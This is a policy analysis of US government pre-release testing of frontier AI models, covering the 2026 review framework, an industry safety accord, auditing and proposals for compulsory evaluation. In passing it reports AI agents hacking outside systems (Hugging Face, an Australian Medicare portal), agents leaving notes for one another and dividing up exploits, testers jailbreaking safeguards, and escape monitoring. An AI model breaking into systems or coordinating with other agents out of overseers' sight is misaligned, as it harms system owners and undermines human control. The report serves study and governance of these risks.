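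OpenAI's additions to its system card between 26 June and 9 July offer some clues about what officials may have asked for. According to the later version, Sol's safeguards are more cautious and block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI warned that this would inconvenience some legitimate users and gave them an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It also said it was taking further steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions. However, OpenAI did not attribute these measures to the government, and the British institute's jailbreaks would have been reason enough for stricter blocking.

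The July card's sections on hacking and safeguards include findings from UK AISI and private testers, but none from CAISI. The omission is surprising if CAISI's tests helped end the restriction. CAISI may have found a problem that OpenAI then fixed, or it may have found nothing that justified a longer wait. Another developer would need to know which happened, because in the first case its model would have to pass a retest, while in the second it would only have to wait for testing to finish.

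### What a repeatable process would have settled

In its June announcement, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It argued that restricted access kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the June order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

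The announcement did not define that phrase. Altman later said government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". Anthropic, which had proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, also wanted the government to apply standards consistently, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Both companies would benefit commercially from faster and more predictable reviews, but their complaint is fair because the GPT-5.6 case left several basic questions unanswered, including when the review started.

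| Possible start of the review | Time until the preview | Time until general release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first shows GPT-5.6 to officials, around late May | About a month | About six weeks |
| Private testers get access to attack the safeguards, 3 June | 23 days | 36 days |
| Altman and Lutnick discuss the release, 24 June | 2 days | 15 days |
| The limited preview begins, 26 June | None | 13 days |

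The June order's 30-day limit covers only the period before a model's release to other trusted partners. If that period began with the first demonstrations, the 30 days had roughly run out when the preview started. The 13 days of the preview wouldn't count, since partners already had the model, so officials could have prolonged the preview for months without exceeding the limit. A better rule would start the clock when government testers confirm that they have working access to the version the developer intends to release, rather than at a White House demonstration, and keep it running until general release.

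The process would also need stated grounds for an extension. OpenAI said on 26 June that the government supported a broader release soon, provided that further testing raised no concerns, but no public rule defined what counted as a concern. An unpatched universal jailbreak or a fault in the testers' harness might justify a few more days. The process would also need a rule for changes made during the review. If a developer only makes its filters stricter, testers can repeat the safeguard tests and keep their measurements of hacking ability. If it retrains the model, they may have to repeat both.

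To select partners, officials would have needed criteria that applicants could check in advance. The criteria might give priority to organisations that maintain widely used software or run critical infrastructure and can keep their access secure. They should also cover foreign organisations, since OpenAI mentioned its global partners. Rejected applicants should get written reasons and be able to appeal. Officials would also have needed to explain the limit of about 20 partners. They had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, so they could evidently handle a longer list, though perhaps not in a few days.

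Finally, the process would have to state when a review ends. It could end when the model scores below a threshold or the developer's fixes pass a retest, but then a slow agency could delay a release indefinitely. It could also end after a fixed time, which protects the developer but could allow the release of a dangerous model if the testers were too busy to finish. A reasonable compromise is a deadline that officials can extend only by identifying a specific unresolved problem in writing.

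One office would also have to announce the result on behalf of the others. Lutnick reportedly wanted approval from every relevant part of the government, CAISI ran the tests, and the June order has the NSA's director decide which models are covered. A source said GPT-5.6 had received a green light, but a White House official denied that anyone had given one. OpenAI could start selling the model, but its competitors had no published decision they could use to work out what their own models would have to pass.

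## The unpublished framework of August 2026

Agencies finished the June order's framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline, about three weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6. The White House has kept the text private, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about a White House briefing on 4 August and spoke to reporters anonymously.

### What officials have confirmed

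On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). An official confirmed the same day that the text was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Neither outlet named its source.

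A day later, Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies had come to Washington to review the "current draft" and that it was unclear whether officials had finished it. The terms people described after the briefing may therefore have changed since.

Accounts also differ on who had seen the text. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, while Semafor reported on the morning of the briefing that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen only an early or partial version.

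Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the briefing. But a source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Nolan also wrote that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. It is unclear whether this agreement commits any of them to submitting a particular model.

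### The reported terms

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and Nolan's source said the same. The two terms are therefore probably vague, although both sources may have attended the same briefing.

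If the description is accurate, the framework may cover more models than the order, which covers only those with advanced hacking abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would pose a national security risk, so it might now qualify. But officials may still apply the NSA's classified hacking threshold and use "national security risks" only as a general description of it. A developer with a strong biology model would have to ask officials whether the framework covers it.

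The phrase "state-of-the-art" has a different problem, because its meaning changes with every new release. Officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June because of its hacking ability. By November the best models were far ahead of it, so a company releasing a new model with the same ability could argue that the new model was not state-of-the-art. Yet that model would be just as useful to a criminal as GPT-5.6 was in June, unless defenders had since fixed the flaws it could find. A fixed threshold of hacking ability would avoid this problem, but it would cover more and more models as the industry improved.

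The government can have a model for up to 30 days. The order counts these days back from the date the model goes to other trusted partners, but the press accounts describe them only as days before release. If a developer gave a model to partners on 17 October and to the public on 31 October, counting back from the public release would leave the testers only 16 days before partners received the model.

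Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late makes the results more relevant, because testers examine roughly what customers will get, but it leaves less time for repairs. Even a nearly finished model can change during a review.

A private test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn shows how much can happen in a few weeks. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant that, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop misuse of biology. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an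 updated variant that refused every such request.

SecureBio found the problem and confirmed the fix well within 30 days, which suggests that a month can be enough for a focused test of safeguards. But a tester who examined only the October variant would have described behaviour that OpenAI later changed. A government review of models "close to release" therefore needs a rule about which changes require another test.

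Testing close to launch also misses anything that happens while a company uses a model internally. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nolan's summary of a conference talk, OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A review limited to the last 30 days before launch could easily begin after an incident like this one.

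The people who spoke to Axios also said that models would be "stored" in high-security environments for the review, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios' word "stored" suggests that the government might hold a copy of the weights, whereas testers usually connect to the developer's servers. The logs could help settle any later dispute over a leak.

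It is not clear whose employees the framework would limit. Nolan took the phrase to mean the developer's staff, who would then lose some or all access to their model during the review. That would be a significant new restriction, since companies use unreleased models for their own work. But the phrase could just as well refer to officials, because the June order requires measures against insiders who might steal or leak a model while the government has it.

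Google's later experience supports the second reading. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it was taking part in the government's voluntary process, and thousands of its employees were already using the model. Google could have complied with a strict ban on staff access only if the restricted period had ended or not yet begun.

Axios reported that officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, will carry out the review. This could bring together people who know about foreign hackers, software testing and biology, but it could also repeat the confusion over GPT-5.6, when a source said the administration had given a green light and a White House official denied that any such permission existed. The accounts of the briefing mention no passing score, written decision or appeal procedure, which are the parts a developer would most need to predict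 the outcome.

On 29 July, three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary. People who attended the briefing could answer part of the first question, but most of the rest remained open.

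### The exclusion of open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios' sources, it also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

One reason for the exclusion is that the framework depends on cooperation, which the administration can't expect from Chinese developers. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Another source said companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

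This explains why the framework could not compel Moonshot to submit a model, but not why it should leave out American developers of open-weight models, who could volunteer as OpenAI can. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

A second reason is that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a government can press a company to switch off a closed model, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5. The government therefore gives up little practical power over existing copies by promising not to restrict open models after release, although it could still discourage American companies from using them.

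The same fact is a strong argument for testing open-weight models before release. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch, the developer can add filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before publishing the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also try to train away the safeguards, so the model's full hacking ability matters more than its refusals.

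That ability is the same whether a model's weights are public or private. Kimi K3, for example, completed the British institute's whole simulated network attack once in July. CAISI and the institute published that result before the planned release of the weights, so governments can sometimes test a foreign open-weight model before its release without a voluntary framework.

Critics disagree about which companies the exclusion helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear a small group of dominant closed-model companies more than Chinese competition. Nolan also reported the opposite worry, that developers of open models avoid the review but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government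 approval.

Both effects are possible because they concern different customers. A start-up that wants the newest model quickly may prefer one that skipped a 30-day review. A bank or federal contractor may want evidence that officials have looked at a model, even if the government never formally approved it.

According to Axios, the administration has considered other ways to deal with Chinese models, including an advisory from the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office discouraging their use, and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations subject to licensing requirements. In 2025 officials also considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. These tools would limit use in the United States but do little about a criminal abroad who had downloaded the weights.

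Leaving Chinese developers out of a voluntary scheme is therefore reasonable, since including them would change little. The case for excluding American developers is much weaker. Officials could accept an open-weight model from an American developer before it is published without claiming any power over it afterwards. This would be consistent with the promise reported in the framework.

### Secrecy and its critics

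The administration has not explained the secrecy in detail. The closest it came was when the White House official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* and did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

According to the remark, the text is not classified. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and Axios reported that the threshold is also classified. Officials could therefore withhold the tests and the threshold while publishing the time limits, the offices involved and the rules for protecting a company's secrets. They may have good reasons to hide some security arrangements, such as where the government keeps the models, but they could remove those passages from a public version.

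Secrecy might also make the framework easier to revise as models improve, though the administration has not given that as a reason. Officials told companies at the briefing that they planned a public event about the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Evidently they wanted to keep only the framework's contents secret.

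Developers who were not invited face the most immediate practical problem. Semafor reported industry concerns that these companies may not opt in because they know too little about the terms. They would have to offer the government their unreleased models without knowing who could use them, how officials would protect them or what would happen if officials found a problem. They could ask for the text privately, but a small company may not know whom to call.

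This may not matter much at first, since Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework, but it would matter a good deal to a small company whose next model was unexpectedly strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had months of contact with the relevant officials and could plan a launch around the review. The small company would have to learn the procedure while its investors and customers waited. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the discussions, and that critics thought this would entrench the largest laboratories.

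Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that neither the framework nor the government's evaluations are public, so outsiders cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. They also can't see which companies helped shape the rules. Publishing the framework would reveal those companies, but it would only partly help outsiders judge the benchmarks, which would remain classified.

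People who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to be in charge.

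Thierer's word "licensing" goes beyond the known facts, since no account of the framework describes a power to stop a release. But the secrecy makes the charge harder to answer. If the framework lets a developer launch on schedule even when officials have concerns, publishing that provision would reassure companies that fear a licence, but it would also alarm people who want the government to be able to block a dangerous model.

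Axios' sources did not know whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond to repeated requests. The question matters especially to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had for years tested American models before their release.

In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the letter. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still private, and it appears to have remained so into December. Officials may have revised the framework since August, but outsiders can't check for changes without the original text.

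### Releases since August

Because the framework is unpublished, the best evidence of how it works is how companies have released their models. Four major releases between September and November offer some clues, but only Google has clearly linked its launch to the government's process.

| Model | First outside access | General release | Public information about US government review |
|---|---|---|---|
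| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September, to a limited set of organisations | Planned for the following days | Unclear whether one took place |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September, to vetted cyber defenders | 13 October | Google took part in the voluntary process, but the dates and findings are not public |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 9 November | Unclear whether one took place |
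| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November, apart from private testers | 17 November | Unclear whether one took place |

Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The first outside users were members of the Fairwind Program, which Google had opened on 3 September to its cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that more than 650 organisations had joined by the end of the month. Members received a version without the usual restrictions on hacking.

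In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced that the model was open to everyone on 13 October, after a limited stage of 13 days. The preview of GPT-5.6 had lasted the same time, but that does not mean the government imposed a standard waiting period. Google gave its own reasons for the delay, including feedback from testers and unfinished work on safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

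Google also did not say when government access began. If officials used the full 30 days allowed before the partner stage, they had the model from 31 August, about six weeks before the public did. But they may have received it only a few days before the announcement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agencies needed the whole period, or whether anything they found affected the launch.

The way partners are chosen seems to have changed since June, when OpenAI admitted about 20 organisations and its chief executive said the government was approving them one by one. Google signed up more than 650 in four weeks, or about 24 a day, so officials probably did not examine each one closely. They may have agreed on criteria with Google or left the choice to the company. Either arrangement would be easier to repeat than individual approval, but rejected applicants could learn why they were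 turned down only if the criteria were published.

OpenAI also began with a limited group when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised wider access "over the coming days". It is unclear whether government testers influenced this short delay, which could also have been an ordinary precaution or a way to manage demand.

If the framework covers any closed model, it should probably cover this OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark on which CAISI had given GPT-5.5 about 41% in July. The two tests may have used different conditions, but the gap is too large for that to matter much here. A developer with a similar model would have good reason to ask what officials had required or requested of OpenAI, if anything.

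OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, lists UK AISI among the outside evaluators of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The British institute must therefore have had access to the model before its release. The framework's provisions for allies, whatever they are, did not prevent OpenAI from working with the institute.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November. Its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, is open to organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity or the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June, by contrast, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 needed the Commerce Department's approval. In the settlement that month, Anthropic promised the government earlier access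 to its future models, so officials may well have tested these two. If so, the length of the review and its effect on the launch are not public.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra directly to the public on 17 November, and this release is the hardest to reconcile with the government's caution in the summer. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its internal policy, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It had rated GPT-5.6 one level lower, yet the government had asked it to limit that model to a few partners.

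Officials may have tested the model before release and found its safeguards strong enough, which is how a well-run review would look from outside. They may have decided that a limited preview had little benefit once other companies had similar models. Or they may not have reviewed the model at all. The public record does not show which explanation is correct, and each would have very different implications for the next developer.

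British testers have published more. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately added any vulnerabilities. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test.

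The institute published these results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, too late for customers who wanted them at launch. But other developers can now compare their models with two publicly released ones, at least on this one network. They have so far received no comparable American result from the August framework.

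## The September 2026 accord and companies' own release checks

The August framework covers government access to a model shortly before release, but developers start checking their own models much earlier. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of public promises about those checks. Trump posted the two-page document, including a page of signatures, on Truth Social.

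### What the companies signed

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A White House statement in December named SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, but it is not among the six signatories.

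The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' alignment and abilities, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive everyone's reports.

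Trump also signed a separate executive order on terminology that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the legal definition of AI stays the same. The accord's title can mislead because researchers usually use the term for AI far beyond human ability, while the accord's promises cover the frontier models that companies are already training and selling.

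The accord followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into real systems. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic reported four break-ins by Claude models, and Meta disclosed its own testing incident in August. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026),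 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

### A promise without penalties

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

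Other laws might still apply. If a company falsely told customers or investors that an outsider had audited its controls, they could accuse it of misleading them. But a company that hired an undemanding auditor and described the audit truthfully would probably be safe from such a claim.

The administration can also apply informal pressure, as it did over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In October its new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including model control and accountability, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days, which run until about mid-February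 2027.

### The dates announced in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. The task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026, and the White House published deadlines that evening. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) give the details.

| Layer | Commitment and date | Still open |
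|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain and when all the controls must be working |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Whether it can delay a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December | What the auditor may examine and when the work must be finished |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January | Whether the committee will publish its conclusions |

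The auditors are due a month before the standards they would judge the company against. A company might therefore ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would later be assessing its own advice.

The board committee and the standards have the same deadline, 31 January, so the committee will probably have no finished audit to read at its first meeting. An auditor needs a record of how controls performed, usually over several months, to judge whether they work in practice. Useful findings are therefore unlikely before the middle of 2027, except on controls that the companies already had.

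*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This could help them agree on common standards. But a joint channel is a poor way to report a serious problem at one company, because officials would need to hear about it directly and quickly.

### What is unknown about the auditors

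The companies have not had to say what their auditors will be allowed to see. An auditor might get unreleased models, internal messages and full test records, or only the company's own summary. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, for example, it relied on that report alone.

Even with generous access, an auditor who only samples transcripts might miss break-ins. Anthropic found three of its break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. If each had appeared in a single transcript, an auditor reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. The auditor could do better by testing the company's search, for instance by planting records of known break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. The auditor would then need access to the company's monitoring system as well as its files.

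In *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026), Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

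Schellman sells this kind of audit, so stricter rules could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case and acknowledges the commercial interest, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument holds despite that interest, because buyers who can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one have little reason to pay for the thorough one, and a developer worried about bad news may prefer the superficial one.

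The four layers mention only one recipient for the auditor's findings, the board committee. The public, customers and CAISI may never see them, and would then know only that an auditor exists. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings. A company could publish these without revealing how to get past its safeguards.

### Auditing controls and testing models

Under the accord, an outside party assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This is quite different from the capability tests that CAISI and UK AISI run.

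| | Audit of controls | Test of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its procedure, and did the procedure work as designed? | What can the model do? |
| Evidence | Records, interviews and samples of past decisions | The model's attempts at set tasks |
| Example of a finding | Staff began using a model before the safety team had finished its review | The model took over a simulated network in 7 of 10 attempts |
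| What it can miss | A danger that the procedure never covered | A required check that staff skipped |

A company could pass an audit and still have a serious problem. OpenAI ran a long automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and an auditor reading the records might reasonably have concluded that the procedure worked. But UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards in every round.

An audit can also find problems that a capability test can't. Measuring how well a model hacks would not have shown that some of Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. An auditor who asked for evidence that someone had checked the connection before each run might have found the error before any model broke into a real system.

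The accord lets companies hire an "auditor or evaluator", so a firm experienced in checking procedures could satisfy it without testing a model. The White House's December statement describes the job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", which would be hard without testing models. The companies have not said which description they will follow.

Desai argues that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies a person to assess everything. A new offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents, combines the two. It pairs SOC 2, a standard examination of how a service company protects data, with quarterly technical tests. That schedule is sensible for products that change often, but a frontier developer can train and release a new model between tests, so it would also need a test before each release.

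### OpenAI's staged review

OpenAI tightened its own procedures in the autumn after its incidents. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test whether a model could escape, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Somebody has to notice a problem before giving that order, so cutting the halt time from an hour to 35 seconds would make almost no difference in a case like Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip, which went unnoticed for two months.

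OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. The company has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write similar documents for regulators.

A safety case for staff use might claim that a model can't reach outside systems without permission. The evidence could include the network settings, failed escape attempts by other strong models and a test of the halting system. A reviewer would look for gaps, such as whether the other models tried hard enough to escape or whether staff may use the model with tools the tests left out. The same model could need a new argument for public release, since millions of customers will use it in ways employees did not.

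OpenAI's new review, which takes place before staff use a model, could catch problems like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. A government review shortly before release would probably come too late to prevent such a break-in. How much OpenAI's review helps will depend on whether reviewers can refuse approval and who can overrule them. The New York Times report about ignored warnings suggests that a company can fail to act even when its staff recognise a danger.

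### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

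Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. This gives staff time to study a model before they rely on it to help build the next one.

The six-week delay to training may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might advance, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. The small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped training.

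Delay was only one of the aims. The six weeks could be useful if Anthropic starts the January run with better protection against theft or better ways to detect misbehaviour, but outsiders can judge this only if the company reports what it changed. The pause on releases is also hard to judge, because "improve" could mean almost anything. Anthropic could define it by using the scale for rating jailbreaks that it proposed in the summer and naming the worst score it would accept for a new model.

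OpenAI's staged review is closer to a repeatable process, since every model has to pass the same two points. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies to each new frontier model. Its six-week delay was a single decision, so other developers can't use it to work out how long a careful company should wait, and Anthropic could decide differently next time.

### Who should choose the examiner

There is a good case for leaving much of this work to the companies. Their staff know how a model was built, can watch it throughout training and see how employees use it, whereas the government may have a model for at most 30 days. Companies can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it repaired ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic did when it withdrew Claude Fable 5. Both paused or delayed training in the autumn without a law requiring it. A government agency would have needed time to find a legal basis for ordering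 this, and might not have found one.

But these advantages are much stronger reasons for having companies run the controls and fix the problems than for letting them choose their own auditors. A company knows where its weaknesses are, so it can write an audit's scope to avoid them. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to soften a finding, even if nobody asks. And a company has the most to lose from bad news when it is racing to release a model before a competitor, which is also when an outside opinion matters most.

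Accounting has had the same problem. In 2002, after the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire and oversee them.

The six signatories could adopt part of that arrangement without waiting for Congress. Each has promised an independent board committee, which could choose the auditor instead of leaving the choice to the managers whose work is being examined. The committee could appoint the firm for a fixed term of several years, so that the firm would not immediately lose the contract over an unwelcome finding. It could also publish the firm's name, its other business with the company and what it was allowed to see. This would not help much where a founder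 controls the votes that elect the directors. In that case, a body outside the company, such as CAISI, would also need the right to see the auditor's full report.

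## Proposals for published rules and required testing

The White House could publish the August framework, with deadlines and an appeal procedure, without asking Congress. Requiring developers to submit their models for testing would almost certainly take a new law. In July the Congressional Research Service gave three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: the developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Required testing would solve only the first problem, so a proposal's criteria and review period matter as much as whether it is compulsory.

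### OpenAI's plan for required evaluation

OpenAI has asked Congress to make testing compulsory. Its paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the June order. OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would measure what a model can do, test its safeguards and recommend fixes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

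Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test a model and finds a universal jailbreak on day 20. An agency with approval power could block the release until the developer fixed the flaw. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model on day 31 with the jailbreak still working, as long as it disclosed the finding. But OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability, so a victim could later show a court that the developer had ignored a government warning.

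Unlike the June order, the plan is compulsory, gives the testing to a civilian body, and covers more than hacking. It also covers biological and other weapons, loss of control over a model, and AI that speeds up its own development. The plan calls for clear thresholds for when an updated model needs another evaluation, which the order lacks.

The main weakness is the timing. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI does not propose a date or say who would decide that CAISI was ready. If CAISI then missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. That is fair to the developer, but a centre as poorly funded as CAISI might miss many deadlines, and the most capable models could then legally go on sale without a completed evaluation. OpenAI does want Congress to give CAISI more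 money, faster hiring and access to classified computers before the requirement starts.

Government purchasing would give companies another reason to comply. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not "undergone" a recognised safety evaluation. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) says "passed" instead, which would be a much stricter rule. Under OpenAI's wording, an agency could still buy a model that did poorly in its evaluation.

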